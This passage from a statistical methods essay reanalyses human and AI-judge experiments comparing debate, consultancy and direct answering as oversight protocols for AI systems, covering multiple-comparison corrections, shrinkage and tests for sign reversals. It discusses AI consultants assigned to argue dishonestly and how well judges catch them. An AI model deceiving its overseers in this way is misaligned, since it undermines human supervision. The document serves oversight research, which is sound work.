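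The protocols can also be compared within each judge. Each of the 21 judges used all four protocols, so a generally careless judge lowered the scores for both debate and consultancy, and this effect partly cancels in the difference between the two scores. It doesn't cancel completely because judges differed much more in how well they coped with dishonest consultants than in how well they judged debates.

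In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) instead gave each participant only one protocol. Half of the 192 participants read GPT-4's arguments for both answers before talking to the model, and the other half talked to it without reading them. They found no overall advantage for the arguments. Their power analysis gave an 85% chance of detecting a small effect (a fifth of a standard deviation) when comparing the participants with the model alone. For an effect of the same size between two groups of 96 people, power would be only about 28%. Differences in skill between participants don't cancel out in this design, so the null result is weak evidence against small benefits.

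### Mixed-effects models

The main alternative to resampling is a mixed-effects model, which estimates the contributions of questions and judges explicitly. If *p* is the chance that a given judgment is correct, a basic version is

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *a* + *b* × debate + question effect + judge effect,

where "debate" is 1 for debate and 0 for consultancy. The model treats the question effects and the judge effects as draws from two bell curves and estimates the width of each. This copes well with uneven data, such as questions with four judgments under one protocol and eight under another, and it handles judges and questions at the same time.

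The model also makes more assumptions. The basic version assumes that debate's advantage, *b*, is the same for every question and every judge. If debate helps a lot on some questions and hurts on others, the standard error of *b* will usually be too small, which is the same mistake as assuming *r* = 1. Letting the advantage vary by question and by judge addresses this, though 47 questions and 21 judges leave little data for estimating that variation. The result is also in log-odds for a typical question and judge, so it has to be converted before it can be compared with a difference in percentage points. Michael and colleagues' judge-adjusted p-value came from a model of this kind that allowed for differences between judges but not between questions.

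Item resampling is the better default for comparing two protocols because it makes fewer assumptions and gives the difference in points of accuracy. A mixed-effects model is a useful check when variation between judges matters as much as variation between questions. If the two methods disagree, there are probably too few questions.

### How firm is the human result?

Khan and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy with p = 0.001 in the static version and p = 0.048 in the interactive one. They don't say which test produced these values in either the main text or the appendices on the human experiment.

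A rough check using the published figures can't settle whether the test ignored the repeated questions. Debate accuracy was identical in the two versions and consultancy averaged 78%, so the mean advantage was about 10 points. The two p-values correspond to differences of 3.3 and 2.0 standard errors, or 2.6 on average, which implies a standard error of about 3.8 points. Treating the roughly 238 judgments per protocol as independent would give 3.4 points, so the test may have ignored the repetition. But a paired analysis by question with a modest *ρ* would also give about 3.8 points.

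The team released its human judgments with its code. Item resampling requires only that each judgment be labeled by question, judge and protocol. The team had those labels, since the paper plots accuracy by question and by judge. The paper doesn't report a reanalysis using item resampling, but one should be possible if the release kept the labels.

The table shows how the two p-values would change if the original test did treat every judgment as independent. The values of *ρ* and *r* are illustrative, not estimates from the data.

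| *ρ* | *r* | Design effect for the difference | Static p | Interactive p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.002 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.40 | 0.005 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.70 | under 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.45 | 0.006 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 2.20 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3.00 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

The static result remains significant in every row except the harshest. The interactive result was barely significant before adjustment, and its p-value stays below 5% only if the same questions are hard under both protocols. Allowing for shared judges would raise both p-values a little further. If two judgments by the same person had a correlation of 0.05, and half of that correlation carried over between protocols, the design effect would increase by about 0.2.

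Pooling the static and interactive versions gives a more precise estimate, with about ten judgments per question under each protocol. With *ρ* = 0.3, the 95% interval for debate's advantage is about 3 to 17 points if *r* = 0.5 and about 1 to 19 points if *r* = 0. Debate therefore probably beat consultancy for these judges on this kind of question, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

### The seven earlier rounds

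In the five weeks before the test phase, Khan and colleagues ran seven smaller rounds with the same pool of judges, using 16 or 32 new questions in each and collecting 2,362 judgments in total. Debate did better than consultancy in every round except the fourth, which had no consultancies.

If the protocols were equal, debate would win six out of six about 1.6% of the time. With a true advantage of 5 points, it would do so about a quarter of the time, and with 10 points, about three quarters (again assuming *ρ* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.5). Six wins are good evidence that debate was better than consultancy in these experiments, but they don't distinguish well between a small advantage and a large one. They also address the weakness of the test phase, since an unlucky draw of 47 questions can't explain results on 128 others.

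The rounds weren't repeats of one experiment, however. The team moved from an older GPT-4 model to GPT-4-Turbo, rewrote the prompts, and changed how it selected persuasive arguments. This makes the streak more impressive in one way, because the advantage didn't depend on a single prompt or model. But the team was also refining its setup after seeing earlier results, and it didn't control for transcript length until the sixth round. Debate may therefore have won the earlier rounds partly because two debaters together wrote more than a single consultant did. The sixth round gave consultants twice as many words per turn to rule this out, and debate still won.

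The seventh round was also imbalanced because consultants used the most persuasive of 16 candidate arguments, while debaters used the best of four and then revised it in response to a critique. More persuasive consultants made AI judges less accurate in Khan and colleagues' other experiments, so this difference could have favored debate. The test phase used the best of 16 for everyone and kept the word limits, so it was the fairest comparison of the series.

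Accuracy in static debate stayed between 86% and 92% across all seven results. With *ρ* = 0.3, chance alone would typically spread seven results from samples of these sizes over about 12 points, and with *ρ* = 0.1, over about 9. The narrower observed range agrees with the voting results, which suggest that differences between questions matter less in debate than the middle rows of the table assume. Michael and colleagues' data also suggest this, since the variance per question and per story was close to the overall variance, but the data included few repeated questions.

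Combining the six rounds with the test phase would give 175 questions judged under both protocols. With the same *ρ* and *r* as before, the margin of error on debate's advantage would shrink to about ±4 points, from about ±7 for the test phase alone. The combined estimate would average over several prompts and two GPT-4 models, which is arguably closer to what a developer wants to know than the result for one setup. But the judgments would still come from the same pool of 21 judges, whom the team picked from 30 candidates for agreeing with the others and writing good explanations. Adding questions therefore can't establish whether less careful people would also do better with debate.

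## Correcting for many protocols, tasks and judges

Khan and colleagues made one main comparison, debate against consultancy, on one collection of stories. In their 2024 experiment, Kenton and colleagues compared up to four protocols on nine tasks with four judge models. Three of the five candidate reversals come from this experiment. With so many comparisons, a few differences may look significant by chance.

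### Nine tasks and four judges

Each task had 128 questions, so pooling the tasks by type gave 384 questions with a hidden text, 640 without one and 128 with images. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5, and only Gemini Pro 1.5 could take images. Debates and consultancies ran for three rounds. For each turn in a debate, Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote four candidate arguments and picked the one it found most persuasive.

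The main comparison covers debate, consultancy and direct answering. Consultancy ran twice on every question, with the consultant defending each answer once. On the tasks with a hidden text, the judges also answered directly with access to the full text, which shows how well they could do without information asymmetry. The study used about 5 million language model calls but at most 1,152 different questions.

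The published error bars are 95% intervals for each protocol's accuracy. Most of the experiments asked each question twice with the answer order switched, so the team averaged the two results before applying the normal approximation, which avoids counting one question as two. But the intervals are calculated as if the 640 questions without a hidden text came from a single pool, when they come from five quite different tasks. The intervals are fine for a claim about those five tasks but too narrow for a claim about tasks of this kind in general, because five is a small sample.

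If exactly one of two protocols were right on a quarter of the questions, the margin of error on their paired difference would be about ±3.9 points for these five tasks. If debate's true advantage also varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 5 points, the margin for the average over all such tasks would be about ±5.9 points.

### How the permutation test works

Error bars on two separate accuracies don't show how uncertain the paired difference is, so Kenton and colleagues also tested each pair of protocols directly. They used the paired permutation test in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing. For debate and direct answering, it works like this:

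1. For each question, record the judge's score after a debate and its score when answering directly. The difference between the two averages is the observed difference.
2. Toss a coin for each question. On heads, swap that question's two scores, so that the debate score counts as direct answering and the other way round.
3. Compute the difference between the averages again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times. This shows what differences turn up when the protocol labels mean nothing.
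5. Find the share of these shuffled differences that are at least as high as the observed one, and the share that are at least as low. Double the smaller share to get the p-value.

Swapping changes nothing on questions where both protocols succeeded or both failed, so when every answer is either right or wrong, the test is the same coin-toss calculation that gave a p-value of 23% for a 16 to 9 split. The test also handles half marks, which a judge can get by being right against one consultant and wrong against the other.

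SciPy adds one to both the count and the total in step 5, so the p-value is never zero. With 10,000 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 2/10,001, or about 0.0002. Such a minimum can matter when researchers correct for many tests. The reanalysis of nine language models that accompanies *evalci* reports the same adjusted p-value, 0.0036, for five gaps between neighboring models, although the gaps range from 1.5 to 6.2 points. This adjusted value is 36 comparisons multiplied by a raw p-value of 0.0001, which looks like the lowest value the resampling could produce.

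Random shuffling also makes the p-value slightly uncertain. A p-value of 0.037 from 10,000 shuffles has a standard error of about 0.003, so another run on the same data could easily give 0.033 or 0.041.

Kenton and colleagues report averaging the two answer orders before computing error bars, but they don't say whether they did this for the permutation test. If they permuted the results from each order separately, their p-values would be too small. With a correlation of 0.3 between the paired differences from the two orders, a reported p-value of 0.037 should then be about 0.07.

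### How many tests there were

The number of tests follows from the design:

| Task type | Judges | Protocols | Pairs of protocols | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | 4 | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| No hidden text | 4 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Images | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 39 |

Kenton and colleagues apply the 5% level to each test and don't mention a correction. If all 39 differences were truly zero, about two would be significant on average. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 86%.

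Both figures overstate the risk. Many of the 39 differences are certainly real, since a judge who can read the text does better than one who can't, and a test can't produce a false positive where there is a true difference. The tests also share questions and protocols, so their errors overlap. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and ran all six pairwise tests. At least one test was significant in 19% of the simulated studies. That is below the 26% expected from independent tests, but nearly four times the 5% that a reader would expect.

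### Three corrections

The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false positive in a family of tests, meaning the set of comparisons that are corrected together. The Bonferroni correction keeps this rate at or below 5%. Under it, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/*m*, where *m* is the number of tests in the family. This limit holds however the tests are related. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation, the correction cut the rate from 19% to 4%.

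Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and is never stricter. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, up to 0.05 for the largest. The first p-value above its threshold and all those after it count as non-significant. Khan and colleagues' two p-values for debate's advantage over consultancy, for example, were 0.001 and 0.048. Bonferroni requires 0.025 for both, so the second one fails. Under Holm, 0.001 passes at 0.025, and then 0.048 passes at 0.05. The only good reason to prefer Bonferroni is that readers can do it in their heads.

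The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false positives among the results it counts as significant. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position *k* with 0.05*k*/*m*, where *m* is the number of tests. The result at the largest *k* that passes counts as significant, as do all results with smaller p-values. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for many positively correlated ones, which probably covers several judges answering the same questions. It applies to the list of significant results as a whole, so the weakest one can have much more than a 5% chance of being false.

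Recent work on language models uses all of these methods. *Talent or Luck?* (2025), a study of attribution bias in language models, reports Benjamini–Hochberg as its main analysis and Holm as a stricter check. Many of its findings remain significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, and fewer do under Holm. Mandujano Reyes compared six models on 1,497 questions and found that 5 of the 15 differences were significant before correction and 3 after either Bonferroni or Holm. A mixed-effects model confirmed only two of those three, because the other had a p-value of 0.0034 against a cutoff of 0.0033, a gap too small to justify believing or disbelieving a ranking.

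### Debate against direct answering without a hidden text

The candidate reversal between judges comes from four tests, one for each judge, on the 640 questions without a hidden text. With GPT-3.5 as judge, debate did better than direct answering (p = 0.037). With Gemini Pro 1.0, the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.1). With Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5, debate did worse. Kenton and colleagues give the p-values for those two judges only in a chart, but the result for GPT-3.5 can be checked without their exact values.

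If exactly one of the two protocols was right on a quarter of the questions, or 160 of them, a 94 to 66 split in favor of debate would give p = 0.033, and a 93 to 67 split would give p = 0.048. A p-value of 0.037 therefore corresponds to an advantage of about 4 percentage points, and a different result on a single question would change the p-value noticeably.

Now suppose the p-values for Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 are very small. Then 0.037 is third in a family of four:

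| Position | Judge | p | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 | very small | 0.0125 and 0.0167 | 0.0125 and 0.025 |
| 3 | GPT-3.5 | 0.037 | 0.025 | 0.0375 |
| 4 | Gemini Pro 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The GPT-3.5 result fails Holm whatever the two unprinted p-values are, because it can't rank lower than third. It passes Benjamini–Hochberg by 0.0005, provided neither unprinted value is above 0.0375. That margin is much smaller than the noise from shuffling. If the exact p-value is 0.037, a fresh set of 10,000 shuffles would give a p-value above the threshold about 40% of the time.

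The GPT-3.5 result passes partly because debate clearly hurt two other judges. Benjamini–Hochberg gets more lenient as the number of clear findings in the family grows. If the family contained only GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, the threshold for GPT-3.5's p-value of 0.037 would be 0.025, and the result would fail. It is hard to see why debate's failure with Gemma 7B should make its success with GPT-3.5 more credible.

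The result for GPT-3.5 is therefore suggestive at best. A reversal between judges requires that debate truly helps at least one judge and hurts another, and the evidence that it helps is weaker than the evidence that it hurts. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the two mid-strength judges indicate "either small or no benefit" from debate, and a correction doesn't change that conclusion. It only weakens the claim that p = 0.037 establishes one half of a reversal.

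### Debate against consultancy

The evidence that debate outperforms consultancy is much stronger. Kenton and colleagues report low p-values for eight of the nine tests of this difference, four with a hidden text and four without. The exception is the one test with images.

"Low" could mean many things, so a useful test is the harshest correction, Bonferroni's, which sets a threshold of 0.0013 for a family of 39. If the protocols disagree on a quarter of the questions, debate would have to lead by about 6.4 points on 640 questions or 8.2 points on 384 to meet it. Those are plausible leads against a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Debate also led across all the tasks. If the protocols were equally good and the nine sets of questions were independent, debate would lead on all nine only 0.2% of the time.

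The exception for images is a little confusing, because the main text says that consultancy was significantly worse than the other protocols on this task, while the appendix says that the difference between debate and consultancy doesn't have a low p-value there. Both statements can be true if the p-value is just under 0.05. Whether the difference stays significant after Holm's correction would then depend on the family of tests. Among the nine tests of debate against consultancy, it would come last in Holm's order, with a threshold of 0.05, and would pass if the other eight had. In the family of 39 it would fail, because at least two results have larger p-values, so its threshold would be 0.0167 or lower.

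The image task had only 128 questions, so a true advantage of 5 or 6 points would usually have been non-significant anyway. The non-significant result is therefore not a sign that debate loses its advantage over consultancy when questions include pictures.

### Which tests belong together

Since the verdict depends so much on the family, here is the GPT-3.5 result again under five choices:

| Family | Tests | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
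|---|---|---|---|---|
| This test alone | 1 | passes | passes | passes |
| The two mid-strength judges | 2 | fails | fails | fails |
| All four judges, no hidden text | 4 | fails | fails | passes if both unprinted p-values are at most 0.0375 |
| Every test of debate against direct answering | 9 | fails | fails | passes only if six other p-values are below about 0.039 |
| Every pair of protocols | 39 | fails | fails | passes if at least 28 others are as small |

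Under Holm, the result is the same for every family except the single test. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, it varies from family to family, and the largest family isn't the hardest to pass. The 39 comparisons include all those with a judge who could read the text, so many of them probably have tiny p-values. Adding obvious differences to a family makes it easier for a doubtful one to pass, so Benjamini–Hochberg results mean little unless the choice of family makes sense.

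A reasonable rule is to correct for every test that could have supported the claim. If the claim is that debate helps some judge on tasks without a hidden text, any of the four judges could have supplied the evidence, so the correction should cover four tests. If the claim is that debate helps anywhere compared with direct answering, the correction should cover nine. A claim about GPT-3.5 alone would involve only one test, provided the researchers had a reason to single out GPT-3.5 before they saw the results.

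Kenton and colleagues do give reasons for focusing on the two mid-strength judges. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so it was clear in advance that there was no gap in ability to study. They consider Gemma 7B too weak to learn much from the protocols, a judgment that seems at least partly based on its performance. Even if both exclusions are fair, two tests remain in the family, and the p-value of 0.037 is not significant under any of the three corrections.

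*evalci* is stricter and corrects for every comparison the analyst ran, including those left out of the write-up. In its reanalysis of nine models, readers care mostly about the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking, but the correction covers all 36 pairs, and three of the eight gaps are not significant. This rule prevents people from dropping inconvenient tests after the fact. The drawback is that unrelated comparisons make each other harder to establish. For example, whether reading the text helps Gemma 7B has nothing to do with whether debate helps GPT-3.5, but correcting over a family of 39 tests treats them as attempts at the same discovery.

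The dispute over Michael and colleagues' human experiment was also about which tests belong in the family. The experiment's four settings make six possible pairs, and p = 0.04 is far above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0083 for six tests. The co-author's reply amounts to arguing that the family contains only one test. This is a good argument if true, and a dated plan published before the data came in would have let readers verify it.

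Mandujano Reyes suggests starting with an omnibus test, a single test of whether any of the models differ, and running corrected pairwise tests only if the result is significant. In the simulation, the omnibus test had a false positive rate of 5%. This first step usually adds little for oversight protocols, because almost nobody doubts that some protocols differ and the interesting question is nearly always about a particular pair.

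### The case against correcting

Corrections make real differences harder to detect. Suppose debate raises a judge's accuracy by 5 percentage points on 640 questions, and the two protocols disagree on a quarter of them. An uncorrected test would detect this difference about 72% of the time. With Bonferroni's correction, that falls to about 52% when correcting for four tests and 25% for 39. Testing more judges on the same questions therefore teaches a researcher more about judges in general, but makes the study less likely to detect a real difference for any one of them.

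Missing a real effect can also do harm. If debate helps mid-strength judges, but researchers drop it because a corrected p-value came out at 0.07, they lose a useful tool. Corrections protect only against false positives, which aren't obviously the worse mistake in an early study meant mainly to suggest what to test next.

There is also a good argument that descriptive work needs no correction. A paper that plots every accuracy with its interval and reports mixed results hasn't claimed any single discovery, and readers can see the whole pattern. Kenton and colleagues' paper is partly like this. But the number of comparisons matters once a reader picks out the most striking difference. The paper also plots accuracy for each task separately, and its design gives 135 pairwise comparisons at that level. Anyone who scans those charts for a task where debate loses is effectively running a large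 share of the 135 tests by eye.

Corrections such as Holm's also ignore agreement between tests. Two moderate results in the same direction are better evidence than either alone, but Holm's method treats the second only as another chance of a false positive. Suppose the non-significant difference for Gemini Pro 1.0 also favored debate. Combining it with the GPT-3.5 result would give p = 0.008 if the two were independent, and about 0.03 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5, which is quite possible for judges answering the same questions. The combined result would still depend on leaving out the two judges whom debate hurt.

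A sensible compromise is to use Benjamini–Hochberg to find tasks or judges worth a larger follow-up study, and Holm for any result that a developer would act on. The correction can also be applied to confidence intervals. Under the assumptions above, the usual 95% interval for GPT-3.5's advantage would run from about 0 to 8 points. Widening it so that four such intervals all contain their true values at least 95% of the time gives about −1 to 9 points. The two intervals are almost the same, whereas a switch from "significant" to "not significant" makes the effect of the correction look larger than it is.

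### Shrinking the estimates

Corrections raise the bar for significance and leave the estimates where they were. A hierarchical model does something different: it pulls extreme estimates toward the average. It assumes that the true differences on several tasks come from a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *τ*. If the observed difference on one task is *D*, with standard error *s*, the shrunken estimate is

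*μ* + *w*(*D* − *μ*), where *w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²).

If the true differences between tasks are large compared with the noise, *w* is close to 1 and each estimate barely changes, but as the noise grows relative to those differences, *w* falls toward 0 and each estimate moves toward the average.

For a single task with 128 questions, *s* is about 4.4 points if the protocols disagree on a quarter of them. Suppose debate's average advantage is 1 point, true advantages vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 3 points, and debate loses by 6 points on one task. Then *w* is 0.32, and the estimate for that task shrinks from −6 to −1.2, which removes most of the apparent reversal. Debate would still have a 69% chance of being truly worse on the task, so a developer who had to choose right away should slightly favor direct answering there.

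Shrinkage also counteracts the exaggeration that Gelman and Carlin describe, because it most reduces the estimates that stand out most in a small study. It also uses the agreement between tests, which corrections for multiple tests ignore. If debate helps on four tasks out of five, the model gives a lower probability that it hurts on the fifth than it would from the fifth task's data alone.

The method assumes that the cases resemble each other, and it is only as reliable as that assumption. The assumption may be tolerable for tasks without a hidden text, although five tasks are far too few to estimate *τ* precisely, and the amount of shrinkage depends heavily on *τ*. It is harder to defend for the four judges, which range from a small open model to the model that wrote the debates and might well be affected differently by a debate as a result. A better statistical model would let debate's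 advantage depend on the judge's ability, but four judges are too few to show much about the shape of that relationship, particularly if the advantage rises and then falls as ability increases.

Pooling also matters less for the judges, because each estimate uses 640 questions and has a standard error of about 2 points. If the judges' true differences had a standard deviation of 5 points, *w* would be about 0.86, and pooling would hardly change the GPT-3.5 estimate.

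### Choices that no correction counts

All of these methods require a list of the analyses, but researchers also make many choices that never appear on that list, such as which tasks to group together, how to score an invalid answer, or which version of a protocol to treat as the main one. If they make these choices after looking at the results, the p-values are too small even when they run just one formal test.

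This can happen without dishonesty. Suppose two sensible ways of scoring the same data give test statistics with a correlation of 0.8. A researcher who reports whichever gives the lower p-value will get a false positive about 8% of the time instead of 5%. Each further choice raises that rate a little more, and since no one records the discarded analyses, a reader cannot know the right *m*.

Kenton and colleagues varied six features of their setup, including the number of rounds and the judge's prompt, and report that these had little effect on accuracy. Six choices with two options each allow 64 versions of the experiment. The paper identifies the version that produced the main results and shows the alternatives one at a time, which is more than most papers disclose. A small effect matters less for a 10-point lead over consultancy than for a 4-point lead over direct answering, where a one-point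 shift up or down could put the p-value anywhere from about 0.01 to above 0.1.

In the conference version, Kenton and colleagues say that they didn't release their code but might later. The Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections need only a list of p-values, so a table of all 39 would let readers correct across whichever family of tests they think is right. Readers would need the judges' answers to each question to fit a hierarchical model or to check whether the permutation test treated the two answer orders separately.

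## Testing whether a difference changes sign

Noise alone can make two small studies rank protocols in opposite orders, and apparent reversals become more likely as researchers compare more conditions.

### How often noise reverses a ranking

Suppose debate is truly 2 points better than direct answering on each of nine tasks, with 128 questions per task. Suppose also that the discordance rate, the share of questions that exactly one of the two protocols gets right, is 0.30. The standard error of the paired difference on one task is then

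√[(0.30 − 0.02²) / 128] ≈ 0.048,

or 4.8 points. The true advantage is only 0.41 standard errors, so debate comes out behind on any given task about 34% of the time (counting half of the exact ties as losses). The chance that debate comes out ahead on all nine is 0.66⁹, or about 2%.

| True advantage on every task | Wrong sign on a given task | Average number of wrong signs | At least one wrong sign |
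|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 34% | 3.1 | 98% |
| 5 points | 15% | 1.3 | 77% |
| 10 points | 2% | 0.2 | 15% |

Kenton and colleagues used nine tasks of this size. If debate had the same small advantage on every task, their charts would still show it losing on about two or three of them.

Noise rarely produces significant results in both directions. If one protocol had the same 2-point advantage on every task, an experiment on nine tasks would show both a significant win and a significant loss for it only about 3% of the time.

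### When only one of two results is significant

A significant result in one condition and a non-significant one in another don't show that the conditions differ. Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*, give the example of two effects, 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first is significant, but the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of 14, which is well within the range of chance.

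A large gap between two p-values can be weak evidence that the effects differ. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) gives the example of p = 0.005 and p = 0.2, which most people would read as strong evidence and no evidence. If they come from two identical experiments, the estimates differ by only about 1.1 times the standard error of their difference. When two experiments have the same true effect and 50% power, exactly one of them will be significant half of the time.

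Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves human accuracy and consultancy doesn't, based on a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in the other. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who talked to a consultant (p = 1.0). These percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people. If those were the group sizes, final accuracy was 8.9 points higher with debate than with consultancy, with a 95% interval from about −6 to +24 (p = 0.24).

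Comparing the changes gives a stronger result, because debate's gain exceeded consultancy's by 18.8 points. If 25% to 45% of participants changed their answers, p would be between 0.01 and 0.06. But the debate group started 10 points lower, probably by chance, and a group that starts unusually low tends to improve anyway. Debate probably helped more than consultancy here, but the evidence is weaker than the contrast between p-values of 0.028 and 1.0 suggests.

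### The interaction test

The right approach is to test the difference between the two differences, which statisticians call an interaction. Let *D*₁ and *D*₂ be debate's observed advantages in two conditions, with standard errors *s*₁ and *s*₂. If the conditions use separate questions, the test statistic is

*z* = (*D*₁ − *D*₂) / √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²),

and the interaction is significant at the 5% level if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the conditions share questions, as when two judges read the same debates, the analyst should first subtract one judge's paired score from the other's on each question. The standard error of the average of those numbers then accounts for the sharing.

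When one protocol's advantage over another is estimated equally precisely in two conditions, the standard error of the interaction (the difference between the two advantages) is twice that of their average. Detecting an interaction as large as the average advantage therefore takes four times as many questions as detecting the average advantage itself.

The result can also depend on the scale. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* discusses this problem for medical trials. If debate raises accuracy from 60% to 70% on one task and from 85% to 95% on another, the gain is 10 percentage points on both, so there is no interaction on that scale. But the odds ratio for the second task is more than twice that for the first. A change of sign doesn't depend on which of these scales is used, because a protocol with higher accuracy also has higher odds.

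### The test for a change of sign

A significant interaction doesn't establish a reversal, since both differences may favor the same protocol. In 1985, Gail and Simon published a test for what they called a crossover interaction, in which a treatment helps some patients and harms others.

With two conditions, the test requires one difference to be at least 1.645 standard errors above zero and the other at least 1.645 below. This keeps false positives at 5% even in the most misleading case without a reversal, where debate has a huge advantage in one condition and none in the other. The first difference will always look positive, so a false positive requires only that the second look clearly negative, which happens 5% of the time. The test's p-value is the larger of the two one-sided p-values, so it reflects the difference with the weaker evidence.

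With more conditions, the test works like this:

1. Divide each difference by its standard error and square the result.
2. Add up the squares for the conditions where debate leads, and separately for those where it trails.
3. Compare the smaller total with a threshold that depends on the number of conditions. At the 5% level, this is 2.71 for two conditions, 5.43 for four and 10.15 for nine.

SAS's *The FREQ Procedure* includes the test for differences between proportions, so it can be applied to accuracies from separate sets of questions. Piantadosi and Gail (1993) proposed an alternative, the range test, in *A comparison of the power of two tests for qualitative interactions*. It uses only the largest and smallest standardized differences, which suits a case where the difference on a single task seems to have the opposite sign from the rest.

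Both tests have low power, as *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* points out. Suppose debate is truly 6 points better on one task and 6 points worse on another, again with a discordance rate of 0.30. With 128 questions per task, the interaction test would detect a difference about 42% of the time, and the change-of-sign test would detect the reversal about 12% of the time. With 640 questions per task, those figures rise to 98% and 76%. If the change-of-sign test finds no reversal in a small experiment, that is therefore weak evidence that the ranking is stable.

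### Human debaters and GPT-4

Michael and colleagues found debate ahead of consultancy when people did the arguing and slightly behind when GPT-4 did. Here is an approximate calculation, using counts reconstructed from rounded percentages and treating sessions as independent:

| Debaters and consultants | Debate | Consultancy | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 84% of 154 | 74% of 96 | +10.5 | 5.3 |
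| GPT-4 | 78% of 87 | 80% of 76 | −2.1 | 6.4 |
| Interaction | | | 12.6 | 8.3 |

The interaction has a p-value of about 0.13 and a 95% interval from about −4 to +29 points. The change-of-sign test gives p = 0.37, because a deficit of 2.1 points with a standard error of 6.4 is almost no evidence that debate was worse with GPT-4.

Michael and colleagues didn't test the interaction. Their model of judge skill compares each of the other three settings with human debate, and those comparisons can't be combined into an interaction test without knowing how the estimates vary together. The model does show how uncertain the GPT-4 half is. For a typical judge, its rounded coefficients imply 79% accuracy in AI debate and 86% in AI consultancy, which puts debate 7 points behind instead of 2. The model also estimates that judges differed far more in AI consultancy than in the other settings. In AI consultancy,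 a judge one standard deviation below average would be right little more than half of the time, and a judge one standard deviation above average would be right about 97% of the time.

According to the paper's abstract, debate gets better and consultancy gets worse with more skilled debaters. The evidence for each trend is a shift of about 6 points between GPT-4 and humans. The approximate p-values are 0.24 for debate and 0.32 for consultancy, so neither trend is established.

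The evidence for a sign change is firmer when comparing honest and dishonest consultants. With human consultants, judges were right 60% of the time when the consultant was dishonest and about 88% when the consultant was honest, assuming half of the human consultants were honest. With GPT-4, judges were right 87% of the time when it was dishonest and 74% when it was honest. Honesty therefore raised accuracy by about 28 points with human consultants and lowered it by 13 with GPT-4. The difference between these two effects is about 41 points, with a standard error near 12 and a p-value of about 0.001.

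GPT-4 was therefore a much worse liar than the debate team, which is a good reason to expect consultancy to do relatively well with it but doesn't show that consultancy was better than debate. The reason may not apply to newer models either, since it depends on a 2023 model's lack of skill. The team also added the AI debaters only in July 2023, so the changes in participants affect this comparison too, and no test can fix that.

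### Tasks with and without a hidden text

The contrast between kinds of task comes from Kenton and colleagues, who compared debate with direct answering using four judge models. They show most of the accuracies only in charts, but their text gives the direction of most results:

| Judge | With a hidden text | Without a hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) |
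| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Debate better | Debate worse |

The difference clearly changes sign only for Gemini Pro 1.5. Debate never helped Gemma 7B, and it scored higher on both kinds of task for GPT-3.5. The Gemini Pro 1.0 result would count as a sign change only if debate truly hurt that judge when there was no hidden text, and p = 0.1 is too weak to show whether it did.

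Gemini Pro 1.5's reversal probably passes the change-of-sign test. Kenton and colleagues describe their results at the 5% significance level, so if both differences met that standard, the test's p-value is at most 0.025. A Bonferroni correction for four judges would lower the threshold to 0.0125, which both differences would meet if their ordinary two-sided p-values were 0.025 or lower. The reversal also makes sense, because debaters with a hidden text can give this judge information it can't otherwise get, while debaters without one are copies of the judge, and half of what they argue is wrong. But since the debaters are no more capable than the judge, this reversal has limited relevance to supervising stronger systems.

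For GPT-3.5, the remaining possibility is that debate's advantage was larger on tasks with a hidden text. On tasks without one, the advantage was about 4 points. If the discordance rate was a quarter on both kinds of task, the advantage with a hidden text would have to exceed roughly 10 points for the interaction to be significant. An advantage that large is quite plausible, since a judge without the text can do little better than guess on some of these questions.

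### How many datasets a claim about tasks rests on

These tests can show that debate's advantage differs between the particular datasets in the experiment. A claim that it differs between kinds of task is less certain, because it rests on only three datasets with a hidden text, five without, and one with images.

More questions can't make up for this. Suppose Kenton and colleagues had asked unlimited questions and knew the true advantage on every dataset. If those advantages varied with a standard deviation of 5 points within each kind of task, the contrast between the two kinds of text task would still have a standard error of

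5 × √(1/3 + 1/5) ≈ 3.7 points.

With only eight datasets, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.45 instead of 1.96, so the margin would be about ±9 points. With 128 questions per dataset and a discordance rate of 25%, the margin would be about ±12 points.

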